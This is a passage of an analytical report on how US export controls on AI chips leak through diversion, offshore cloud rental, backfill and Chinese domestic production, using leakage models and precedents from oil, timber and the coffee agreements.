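# Leakage under export restrictions on AI chips and compute: how production and trade shift to countries outside the rules

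## What leakage means and how AI chips are restricted

The United States does not let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its Blackwell processors to customers in China. A Chinese company can still buy a Blackwell chip re-exported from a third country, rent one in a data centre there, or buy a processor from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, instead. Each option gives the company some of the computing power that the United States meant to withhold.

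This is leakage: the part of a restriction's intended reduction that production, trade or use outside its reach offsets. The leakage rate puts a number on it:

leakage rate = offsetting quantity ÷ quantity withheld

A leakage rate of 0 means no offset, and a rate of 1 means a complete offset. In an invented example, a ban keeps 100,000 chips a year from Chinese buyers. They then obtain 15,000 of the same chips through smugglers, rent the equivalent of 20,000 abroad, and buy Chinese chips that are equivalent to another 10,000 and that nobody would have made without the ban. Together these offset 45,000 of the 100,000 chips, so the leakage rate is 0.45.

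The condition "that nobody would have made without the ban" is the main difficulty in estimating leakage, because it requires a guess about what China would have bought and made without the controls. Huawei would build AI chips even if Washington lifted every control, because Beijing wants a domestic supply, so only the extra output counts as leakage. The quantity withheld is just as hard to estimate. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, an older type that Washington had agreed to license for China, were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The United States was not withholding those chips, even though China lacked them.

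In this report, participants are states that apply a restriction, and all other states are non-participants. The non-participant that the participants want to deprive is the target, which for most AI chip controls is China. The other non-participants, such as Malaysia, are third countries. Leakage can come from the target or from third countries.

### Four channels

Diversion means moving restricted goods to the target country through a third country in breach of the rules. It is illegal under US law, and may also break the third country's law if someone falsely declares where the goods are going. US agencies suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, published in The Korea Times (2026).

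Megaspeed also supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips that stay in Southeast Asian data centres. The legal position of this offshore access is different. Until November 2026 US rules governed the shipment of chips and had no separate control on renting them out, so Chinese firms could use rented capacity outside China, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, now maintains that an older control on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China always covered some of these arrangements, though most lawyers would have called them lawful. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS holds that a licence was necessary if the Chinese firm had bought the chips, even indirectly, or if it used more than half of the data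 centre's computing power. BIS has invited companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves.

Backfill happens when a supplier outside the restriction makes a sale that a restricted supplier had to forgo, for example when a chip designer in a third country takes an order that Nvidia must refuse. This is lawful as long as the supplier's product is outside US jurisdiction, which is hard to achieve for advanced chips.

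The last channel is domestic substitution, in which the target country makes for itself what it can no longer import. Huawei breaks no Chinese law by making a processor, but it may have obtained some of the parts in breach of export controls. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. A Chinese chip with smuggled memory belongs to both the smuggling and domestic substitution channels, so an analyst who adds up separate estimates of smuggled parts and Chinese output can easily count it twice.

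The channels also compete with one another. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, expect that tighter limits on cloud rental would push some firms back towards buying hardware, and so towards smugglers, while freer sales of H200s inside China would reduce the demand for rented machines. This is an argument about incentives rather than a measurement, but it seems right, and it means that a fall in one channel is weak evidence that total leakage has fallen. (Licensed sales are not leakage at all. A licence simply makes the quantity withheld smaller.)

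### A ban on one destination and a quota on supply

"Restriction" can mean two different policies. A destination ban forbids sales to one country but lets the producer sell the same goods elsewhere. A supply quota caps how much producers may make or export, whoever the buyer is.

Suppose the world makes 10 million AI chips a year, of which China would buy 1 million. Under a ban, Nvidia sells that million to other customers, and it may lose few sales overall while orders exceed manufacturing capacity. World output stays at or near 10 million. Many of the chips that China cannot buy go to third countries, and any of them could be diverted to China or rented to Chinese users. Smugglers profit from the gap between the price in China and the price elsewhere.

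Suppose instead that the participating producers agree to make 1 million fewer chips. There is no withheld stock to smuggle, apart from any chips they secretly make above their quotas. But the price rises for every buyer, which gives producers outside the agreement a reason to expand. If they add 300,000 chips, the leakage rate is 0.3. How far they respond depends on their supply elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows a one per cent change in price. Leakage from a ban therefore depends largely on how well existing chips are policed, with new production as a secondary, slower route. Under a quota, nearly all leakage comes from new production.

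Some export rules look like quotas but do not cap production. When the United States opened the way for H200 sales to China, it limited them to half the number of units that the seller ships to customers in the United States. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), does not limit how many H200s Nvidia may make. It does require the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. That condition matters only when capacity is short, because making a chip for one country then means making one fewer for another.

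### How an AI chip is made, and how to count chips

The making of an AI chip has five stages, and different firms, mostly in different countries, dominate each.

1. **Design.** Nvidia draws up the circuits in the United States and leaves the manufacturing to others. Huawei is its main Chinese counterpart.
2. **Chipmaking tools.** ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the other equipment.
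3. **Fabrication.** TSMC turns silicon wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. SMIC is the leading Chinese manufacturer.
4. **High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron stack memory dies on top of one another, so that data can move in and out of the processor fast enough to keep it busy. CXMT is building up production in China.
5. **Packaging and server assembly.** TSMC mounts logic dies and memory side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. One Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Companies such as Foxconn then build the finished chips into servers, the form in which data centres usually buy them.

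Chips differ so much in speed that the number of units is a poor measure of how much computing power has leaked. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length puts ratings at different precisions on one scale. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is rated at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 8,000. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, is about twice as fast, so its TPP is roughly 16,000. Nvidia's newer B300 reaches 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 54,000.

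An H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses the same figure in a more familiar unit, the number of H100s with the same rated speed. An Ascend 950DT counts as half an H100e and a B300 as a little over three. Epoch AI, the source of these speed ratings, cautions that the unit leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software, and that Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice than the conversion suggests. A leakage rate in H100e will therefore tend to overstate how much of the lost computing power Chinese chips restore. Smuggled or rented Nvidia chips don't need this correction.

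### How US rules reach chips made abroad

An Nvidia chip can go from a factory in Taiwan to a server maker in Malaysia and then to a buyer in Shanghai without entering the United States, but US law still covers it through the foreign direct product rule. The rule subjects an item to US export controls, even if it was made wholly outside the United States with no American parts, if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or was made by equipment that is itself such a product. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a law-firm commentary, describes the rule's breadth with some astonishment.

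An Nvidia AI chip made by TSMC is subject to US rules from the moment it exists, because the design is American technology and TSMC's production lines include American equipment. The National Law Review (2026) notes that the chip remains subject to those rules after another firm builds it into a foreign-made board or server. Anyone who then sends the server to China, whatever their nationality, needs a US licence. Since November 2023, shipments to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China have also needed a licence, even when the company takes delivery elsewhere. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises guidance in which BIS had to repeat this requirement. The repetition suggests that not every exporter had understood it.

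In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the idea with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A single American-origin chip inside a foreign-made machine can now be enough to bring the machine under US control. This applies to certain chipmaking tools shipped to China and to a wider range of tools shipped to listed Chinese factories. Because BIS also presumes that such machines contain an American-origin chip, Mondaq's commentary concludes that the rule affects practically every chipmaking tool in the world. The same package put controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

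The rule blurs the division between participants and non-participants. A firm may fall under the restriction even if its own government has never adopted it, which prevents much of the backfill that one would otherwise expect from Taiwan or Korea. But legal jurisdiction does not ensure enforcement. A US licence requirement that applies in Singapore does not place American inspectors there, and when Commerce Department agents checked Megaspeed's sites, they did so alongside Singapore's own law enforcement.

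### The controls since October 2022

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools, and mainly targeted China and Macau. They also restricted what Americans anywhere could do to support work in these areas, even when no American product was involved. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes both this rule and its revision a year later.

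The revision of October 2023, in force from 17 November, was in large part a response to leakage. The original rule had covered a chip only if it had both high computing speed and fast connections to other chips, so a designer could avoid the rule by slowing the connections alone. BIS dropped the connection test. It added a limit on performance density (performance relative to chip area) so that buyers could not assemble the same power from many smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). BIS had also seen Chinese entities obtain restricted goods through third countries, so it extended the licence requirement to many more destinations, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. By 2026 the list had about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

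Nvidia then designed the H20, a slower chip that fell below the new limits, for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 as well, which stopped sales. It reversed course in July, when Nvidia announced that it had assurances that licences would follow. (The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, with its caps on individual countries, had by then come and gone without enforcement.)

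A larger loosening came in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by moving applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, until then the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, which implies a similar ratio between the two chips. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

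The new policy covered only one route. An H200 could go to a buyer in Beijing if it first passed through a testing laboratory in the United States, where it also incurred a 25 per cent tariff. The presumption of denial still applied if someone shipped the same chip to that buyer from Singapore or delivered it to the buyer's own data centre in Malaysia. Supplying the same chip to the same buyer could therefore be a licensed sale or a case of diversion, depending on the route.

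Deliveries followed licences much more slowly than some had expected. Tang and Tran report estimates that the policy would let Chinese firms buy just under a million H200s. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the number of licensed buyers was growing in July but shipments were still negligible. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but that figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200, as Financial Express points out in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. The day before, BIS had released the rule that extends licensing to chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. The rule took effect on 19 November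 2026.

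## What economic models predict

When a supply quota raises the price, producers outside the agreement make more and buyers use less. Leakage is high when outside producers respond more strongly than buyers do. Economists have modeled this mainly for oil and timber, because a country that leaves oil in the ground or trees standing gives other countries a reason to pump and cut more.

### Leakage from a supply quota

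Suppose participants and non-participants sell the same good at one world price. Non-participants produce a share s of world output and have a supply elasticity ε. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one per cent.

The participants now withdraw one per cent of world output and hold the rest of their production at the quota. The price rises by x per cent. Non-participants raise their own output by εx per cent, which adds sεx per cent to world output. Buyers cut their purchases by ηx per cent. The market clears when the two changes add up to the missing one per cent:

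sεx + ηx = 1

The price increase is therefore x = 1 / (sε + η). The part of the gap that non-participants fill is the leakage rate, L:

L = sε / (sε + η)

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive a general version for oil, in which a supplier that does not react to the price counts as zero. A binding quota makes participants behave this way. Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, reach the same result, in different notation, for forests that a government closes to logging.

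For example, if world output of a commodity is 100 million tonnes and non-participants produce 40 million of that, their share s is 0.4. The example assumes that non-participants' supply elasticity ε is 1 and that the demand elasticity η is 0.4 in absolute value. Participants then cut output by 1 million tonnes. Each 1 per cent rise in price adds 0.4 million tonnes to non-participants' output and reduces demand by 0.4 million tonnes, so the price must rise by 1.25 per cent to close the gap. Non-participants supply an extra 0.5 million tonnes, half of the cut, so the leakage rate is 50 per cent.

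Leakage reaches 100 per cent only if buyers would buy the same amount at any price, or if producers outside the rules can expand output without limit at the current price. Supporters of oil drilling in the United States have sometimes claimed that leakage is 100 per cent, but Prest and colleagues consider both conditions implausible for oil.

The formula also implies that a larger share leaks when the restriction is small. With both elasticities equal to 1, Murray and colleagues calculate leakage of about 47 per cent when the closed forests had supplied a tenth as much timber as the open ones. If they had supplied equal amounts, the formula would give 33 per cent. A narrow coalition therefore loses a larger share of its reduction to leakage than a broad one, although fewer tonnes leak in total.

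These predictions apply to small changes in a single competitive market. After a large cut, the elasticities of buyers and producers may differ from what they were before. An outside producer with market power may also choose to limit its output and benefit from the higher price.

Participants can avoid leakage entirely if they cut their own purchases by as much as they cut their output. The world price then stays the same, so outsiders have no reason to expand production. Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals* makes this case for oil. Holtsmark (2018), in *Supply side climate policy in Norway*, traces it to Michael Hoel's 1994 finding that a tax on production works best together with a tax on consumption.

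### How leakage grows over time

Supply elasticity is low in the first months, when producers outside the rules can only increase output from existing plants, and higher once new plants open. Buyers also adapt, usually by finding substitutes. In the table, s is fixed at 0.4 and the elasticities are invented.

| Period | ε | η | Leakage rate | Price rise for each 1% withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
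| Existing plants only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9% | 2.3% |
| Some new equipment | 1 | 0.4 | 50% | 1.25% |
| New plants | 3 | 0.4 | 75% | 0.6% |
| New plants, and buyers have adapted | 3 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.5% |

A quota can thus look very effective in its first year but lose most of its effect later. The table understates the change because the outsiders' share rises as they expand.

Economists usually describe a cartel or near-monopolist as a dominant supplier facing a competitive fringe of small producers. The fringe sells as much as is profitable at the market price, and the dominant supplier takes this into account when choosing its output. The demand left for the dominant supplier has an elasticity of (η + sε) / (1 − s), and its most profitable margin, as a share of the price, is 1 divided by that elasticity. This margin is 75 per cent in the second row of the table and 37.5 per cent in the third.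 The fringe's response, sε, both causes the leakage and reduces the dominant supplier's pricing power.

That market power can be considerable while it lasts. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimates that the International Coffee Agreement raised the coffee price 75 per cent above its level under ordinary competition among exporters. A supplier that restricts output for profit will tend to relax the restriction as producers outside it grow, but a government that restricts exports for security has no profit signal to show when the policy has stopped working.

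### Estimates from oil and timber

Leakage in the oil market can't be observed directly, because no record connects the closing of a well in New Mexico to increased production elsewhere. Prest and colleagues therefore calculate leakage from elasticities that other economists have measured. They collected 21 estimates for demand, which average 0.33 in absolute value, and nine for supply, which average 0.42. They left out very short-run demand estimates because oil can be stored and the response that matters takes years.

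When the restriction closes a single field, nearly all producers are outsiders, so s is close to 1 and leakage is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56 per cent. Prest and colleagues also drew 10,000 random pairs from the published elasticities and found average leakage of 57 per cent. With the same elasticities, the formula would give about 34 per cent for a coalition with 60 per cent of world output.

*Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) has stronger evidence on the supply side because it uses companies' actual responses to 84 reforms of oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019. It compares the same companies' operations in countries with different taxes. A tax increase of one percentage point reduced exploration by 2.6 per cent but had no measurable effect on output from existing conventional fields. Shale and other unconventional fields did respond.

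They then put these responses into a model of the oil market up to 2100 and simulated a tax surcharge of 20 percentage points in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Leakage was 16–37 per cent in the first five years and 58–82 per cent by the end of the century. Over the whole period, producers elsewhere offset 47–73 per cent of the OECD's reduction. Early leakage came from unconventional fields, which can expand quickly, and later leakage came from new discoveries. They found no sign that companies moved exploration from taxed to untaxed countries, so the leakage came through the world price.

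These ranges reflect the demand elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 that Ahlvik and colleagues had to take from earlier work. They add that the true leakage rates may be lower, since the model leaves out consumers' growing ability to switch away from oil. Companies may also have thought the tax changes were temporary, and might respond differently to a policy they believed was permanent.

Leakage was higher for timber after the US government began sharply reducing sales from federal land in the west in the late 1980s. In *Federal timber restrictions, interregional spillovers*, Wear and Murray (2004) use a model of the lumber market to estimate that the reduction raised lumber prices by roughly 15 per cent in the mid-1990s, while producers in the southern United States and Canada sold more. In a later presentation, Murray estimates that increased production elsewhere offset 84 per cent of the reduction.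 Other regions already had trees ready to cut, whereas a newcomer to chipmaking has no comparable supply to draw on.

### When diversion pays

Under a destination ban, the price in the target country, P(T), rises above the world price, P(W). A smuggler buys at P(W) and spends an amount c on freight, shell companies and false papers. With probability q the authorities catch the shipment, and the smuggler loses the goods and pays a penalty F. Diversion pays on average when

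(1 − q) × P(T) > P(W) + c + qF

Suppose a server costs $300,000 on the world market, evasion costs $30,000, the chance of being caught is 10 per cent and the penalty is $500,000. Smuggling pays once the server sells for more than about $422,000 in the target country, a premium of 41 per cent. If the chance of being caught doubles, the required premium rises to 79 per cent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise argues for enforcement that makes smuggling more expensive. Exporters or chip owners could falsify the evidence behind most of the checks it proposes, but each check adds cost and friction, and these compound when an enforcement agency uses several checks together. Penalties are less effective against a trader whom US courts cannot reach, who may lose little more than future supplies.

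Every smuggled server makes servers less scarce in the target country, so smuggling tends to push the premium down until it just covers the cost of evasion. If smugglers could work at the same cost per server on any scale, the premium in this example would settle at 41 per cent. With a straight-line demand curve and an elasticity of 1 at the world price, buyers would still get 59 per cent of what they would have bought without the ban. Actual smuggling should be lower, because c and q increase with the quantity smuggled, as large volumes attract attention and reliable middlemen are few.

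The premium is therefore a poor guide to how much is leaking. It tells an analyst what the last smuggled server cost to bring in, but says little about how many came before it. A low premium may mean that smuggling is easy, or that buyers have lost interest because they have an alternative. Rental abroad is one alternative. If a Chinese company can legally rent the same server and would pay only 20 per cent more to have it at home, smuggling at a 41 per cent premium finds no customer in that company. (Export quotas can open a gap as well. Bohman and Jarvis (1990), in *The International Coffee Agreement*, model a market in which exporters sold coffee at a discount to countries outside the agreement.)

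### Adding up the channels

For a ban, the four channels of leakage fit into one accounting identity:

leakage rate = (diverted + rented + backfilled + extra domestic output) ÷ sales withheld

Each term should cover the same period and use the same unit, such as H100-equivalents. An investigator could in principle count diverted chips using shipping and court records, and rented chips using data centre contracts. Not all of the rentals would be leakage, because some Chinese firms would rent chips abroad even without a ban to serve customers there.

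The other three terms (backfill, domestic output and withheld sales) cannot be measured from records, because each depends on what would have happened without the ban. With backfill, for example, a foreign chip designer might have won the order anyway. Prest and colleagues face the same problem with oil, where paying an owner to close an unprofitable field achieves nothing if the field would have closed anyway.

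An estimate of the leakage rate can depend more on the assumed counterfactual than on the chip counts. Suppose investigators find 100,000 diverted chips, 150,000 rented ones, no backfill and 400,000 made in the target country, all in H100-equivalents. Two analysts accept these counts but disagree about what would have happened without the ban. The first thinks the country would have made 350,000 chips and imported 1 million, so the ban led to 50,000 extra domestic chips and the leakage rate is (100,000 + 150,000 + 50,000) / 1,000,000, or 0.3. The second thinks it would have made 200,000 and imported 600,000, which gives a rate of 0.75.

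Comparing exports before and after a restriction can give an even less accurate estimate of leakage. From 1996 to 2001, an agreement between Canada and the United States restrained softwood lumber exports from some Canadian provinces but not others. *Estimating Export Response in Canadian Provinces to the Canada US Softwood Lumber* (Gulati and Malhotra, 2006) reports that exports fell by 2 per cent from the restrained provinces, rose by 75 per cent from the others, and rose by 17 per cent in total. These percentages imply that the unrestrained provinces added about 12 times as much as the restrained ones lost. That is not a plausible leakage rate, because much of the growth may have had nothing to do with the agreement. Exports from the restrained provinces would probably also have grown without the agreement, so it withheld more than the 2 per cent decline.

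The identity does not include stockpiling. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists stockpiling, along with cloud workarounds and faster domestic innovation, among the ways Chinese firms responded to chip controls. Chips that a firm buys legally before a ban begins are not leakage, but they delay the shortage. An analyst who looks only at the first year after a ban may therefore credit smugglers or local chipmakers with computing power that came from stockpiled chips.

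### When the assumptions fail

The quota formula applies only when the price changes. A chip supplier with a long order book may instead keep its list price and choose which customers get deliveries. Customers with low priority then go to other suppliers even though no price has changed. Leakage is high from the start if a rival has idle production lines and can fill their orders at once, but a rival whose lines are full can add almost nothing until it builds more. An elasticity estimated from past prices would not capture this difference.

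The formula also assumes that outsiders return to their old level of output when the restriction ends and the price falls back. That is doubtful in an industry where firms learn by doing. Suppose a chipmaker's unit costs fall by 20 per cent each time its cumulative output doubles, and a ban brings the next doubling forward by two years. The chipmaker gets the lower costs two years early and keeps them if the ban ends. The proof that leakage stays below 100 per cent assumes upward-sloping supply curves, meaning that extra output costs more to produce. If learning is strong enough, however, extra output makes later output cheaper, and over a long period the additional production could exceed the quantity withheld.

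State subsidy causes a different error. If a government pays for chip factories whatever the price of chips, their supply elasticity is zero and the formula predicts no leakage from them. That is right if the government would have built them anyway. It is wrong if the restriction persuaded the government to build them. To allow for this, let a be the output that the government adds for each unit withheld, regardless of price. The market then has only 1 − a left to fill, and total leakage becomes

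L = a + (1 − a) × sε / (sε + η)

In the commodity example, the price response alone gives leakage of 50 per cent, and a value of 0.3 for *a* raises it to 65 per cent. Nobody can estimate *a* from oil or timber prices, because it measures a political decision.

Finally, producers outside the rules may not sell the same good. Murray and colleagues find that leakage from US forest programmes ranges from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent, and stress the importance of how easily buyers can replace the protected timber with other timber. Poor substitutes reduce leakage in two ways, because fewer buyers switch and each replacement is less useful to those who do. The oil and forest studies account for the second effect by weighting each replacement barrel or log by its carbon. Counting chips in H100-equivalents similarly adjusts for speed. If outside producers replace half the withheld chips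 with chips half as fast, leakage is 50 per cent in units but 25 per cent in computing power.

### Chokepoints and the value of an alternative

Restricting an input that has almost no other source can do damage out of proportion to the supplier's market share. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a powerful state, or hegemon, that threatens to cut off inputs unless foreign firms or governments do as it asks. The hegemon's power over a country is the loss that the country's firms would suffer if they refused and lost those inputs.

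Let ω be the share of a country's imports of some input that the hegemon controls, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can swap one foreign source for another. If the hegemon cuts off its share, the price index of the imported input rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Clayton and colleagues use σ = 6 for goods and σ = 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. The formula then gives these multiples of the original price:

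| Share controlled (ω) | Easy to replace (σ = 6) | Hard to replace (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 366 |

The first few per cent of alternative supply matter most. If rivals raise their share of a hard-to-replace input from 10 to 20 per cent, the price multiple falls from 19 to about 8. In the quota formula, which treats all units as identical, a similar change in the outsiders' share would change the leakage rate only modestly. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a small or medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if it has an alternative provider with a tenth of the market.

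Their model also explains why some substitution begins before any ban. Governments that expect coercion subsidise a home alternative in advance, even an inferior one, to reduce the harm from a cut-off. With economies of scale, each firm that switches to the home alternative makes it better for the next. This gives the hegemon reason to hold back. It can sell cheaply, so that foreign rivals never reach an efficient size, or commit to limits on coercion, so that other countries feel less need for a home alternative. A US government that licensed older chips to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia hardware would be following this logic.

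In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), the same economists ask whether a hegemon should press foreign firms or their governments. Firms can be easy to coerce because each weighs only its own private cost, which may be far below what its compliance is worth to the hegemon. A government is harder to coerce, but Clayton and colleagues point out that it may influence domestic firms that the hegemon has little direct power over. When Washington wants a foreign toolmaker to stop serving Chinese factories, it can press the company or its government.

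These models measure leverage, not leakage. They assume that the hegemon wants a concession and doesn't have to carry out its threat if the threat succeeds. The chip controls, however, are meant to deny China the chips themselves. The calculations also assume that a cut-off is complete. A rough way to allow for smuggling is to count diverted goods as another source outside the hegemon's control. A state that controls all of the supply of an input but loses a tenth of it to smugglers would then have about as much leverage as one that controls 90 per cent and loses nothing.

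## Coffee, rubber and tin: the record of commodity agreements

For much of the twentieth century, governments of countries that exported coffee, rubber or tin tried to raise prices by restricting supply. Their agreements leaked in two ways. In trade leakage, existing goods reach buyers whose supply the members meant to limit, usually through a country outside the agreement. In production leakage, growers or miners outside the agreement increase their output. The coffee quotas of 1963 to 1989 leaked mainly through trade, while the restrictions on rubber and tin leaked mainly through production. Much of the difference arose because importing countries policed the coffee quotas but did not keep outsiders' rubber or tin off their markets.

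### Coffee before 1962

Brazil at first acted alone to raise the world price of coffee, by storing some of its crop after large harvests. It could do this because it supplied 80 per cent of the coffee traded internationally in the early 1900s, according to *The Rise and Decline of Rent-Seeking Activity in the Brazilian Coffee Sector* (Jarvis, 2005). Growers elsewhere also benefited from the higher price. *The World Coffee Market and the International Coffee Agreement* (Pieterse and Silvis, 1988) reports that Colombia's exports tripled between 1920 and 1930, partly because of the Brazilian policy. African production was also growing quickly.

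Brazil went on to destroy 78 million 60-kilogram bags of stored coffee between 1931 and 1944, equal to three and a half years of production at its late-1930s rate. It repeatedly asked other Latin American exporters to share the burden, but none would. Production leakage became too large for even a dominant supplier to tolerate, so in 1937 Brazil decided to win back its market share, and within two years its exports rose from 12.1 million to 17.1 million bags.

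The exporters tried again in the late 1950s, this time together. Seven Latin American countries agreed on quotas for the 1957/58 season, and fifteen joined a successor agreement in 1958. France and Portugal brought in their African colonies the next year, but prices kept falling. These agreements had no formal way to check what each member shipped, and Pieterse and Silvis note that fraud was frequent.

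### How the quotas worked

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 brought in importing countries. The most important was the United States, which bought more than half of the world's coffee imports in 1960 (Foli 1995, *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*). By the mid-1980s the agreement had 50 exporting and 25 importing members, which together accounted for 99 per cent of production and about 85 per cent of consumption. Quotas were in force from 1963 to 1972, from October 1980 to early 1986, and from October 1987 to July 1989. Between these periods, prices were high or the members could not agree.

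The United States supported the coffee agreement even though it raised the price Americans paid. *Fighting Communism Supporting Collusion* (Galiani, Paz y Miño and Torrens, 2024) attributes this to the Cold War. The US government feared that poor coffee-growing countries would turn to the Soviet Union, and a higher coffee price sent them money. Foreign aid would have done this too, but American taxpayers would have borne the whole cost, whereas coffee drinkers in Europe and elsewhere paid part of the higher price. The money also went to landowners, who had reason to resist communist movements in the countryside. Large American roasting companies supported the agreement as well. Jarvis adds that some of them had just negotiated discounts with Brazil and Colombia and apparently expected the quotas to protect this advantage over their competitors.

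Under the 1983 coffee agreement, members agreed on a global quota each year and aimed to keep an average of coffee prices between $1.20 and $1.40 a pound. If the average over 15 days rose above $1.40, exporters could ship another million bags. Further increases followed at $1.45 and $1.50, and if the price stayed above $1.50 for 45 days, the quotas lapsed until the price came down again. The quota shrank by a million bags when the price fell to $1.20, and shrank again at $1.15.

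Dividing the global quota among exporters was harder. The written rule weighted past exports at 70 per cent and current stocks at 30 per cent, but members never applied it and bargained over shares instead. Brazil kept about 30 per cent of the basic quota and Colombia about 16 per cent through the early 1980s, even though other countries were expanding faster.

### Why importing members could police them

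Each exporting country received stamps for exactly its quota of coffee. Every shipment to an importing member had to carry a certificate of origin with the stamps attached, and customs officers there turned away coffee that arrived without them. Coffee re-exported from one importing member to another needed a re-export certificate. The International Coffee Organization, which ran the system from London, introduced the stamps in the mid-1960s because traders had often forged the earlier certificates.

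On the official figures, compliance was very good. In the five seasons from 1980/81, exports to members stayed within 1.5 per cent of the global quota and exceeded it by at most 0.5 per cent. These figures exclude coffee imported under false papers.

Importing members also promised in 1962 to limit their purchases from non-member producers to the 1960 to 1962 average. A coffee-growing country outside the agreement therefore could not increase its sales to the most important markets, which gave it a strong reason to join. This is why there was so little production leakage. Foli cites a demand elasticity of about 0.2 for coffee. If outsiders grow 1 per cent of the world's coffee, the leakage formula gives about 5 per cent, even with a supply elasticity as high as 1.

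Chinese customs officers do not enforce American licence rules on AI chips. They are the officials best placed to stop smuggled servers, but they work for the government that the controls are designed to deprive of those chips. When Beijing holds up shipments of Nvidia chips, it does so for its own reasons.

### Cheap coffee for non-members

The quotas covered only sales to importing members. Exporters could sell as much as they liked to everyone else, including the Soviet bloc and much of the Middle East. Pieterse and Silvis give the following figures. No quotas were in force in the first season.

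| Season | Exports to non-members (million bags) | Share of all exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1976/77 | 4.6 | 8.6% |
| 1980/81 | 7.8 | 13.1% |
| 1981/82 | 9.0 | 14.1% |
| 1982/83 | 10.5 | 16.0% |
| 1983/84 | 10.0 | 14.3% |
| 1984/85 | 11.4 | 16.5% |

Members were supposed to charge non-members the same price as they charged members, but they offered discounts, which grew as surpluses built up. Prices in Herrmann (1989), *National Interests in International Commodity Agreements*, imply that non-members paid 24 per cent less than members in 1982 and 38 per cent less in 1983. By mid-1984 they were paying about half the member price, according to Pieterse and Silvis.

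Selling this cheaply made sense for a country with a surplus. A 1975 frost in Brazil tripled real coffee prices, and growers in many countries responded by planting trees. Coffee trees take three to five years to bear fruit and can then bear for decades. Clearing land and planting are the main costs, so growers usually pick the crop even when the price is low. By the early 1980s the new trees were producing more than the quotas allowed. Coffee above the quota could not earn the member price, whatever its quality. Its owner could store it for three to five years at most, or sell it to a non-member for whatever that buyer would pay. Many exporting governments also had heavy foreign debts and needed foreign currency immediately.

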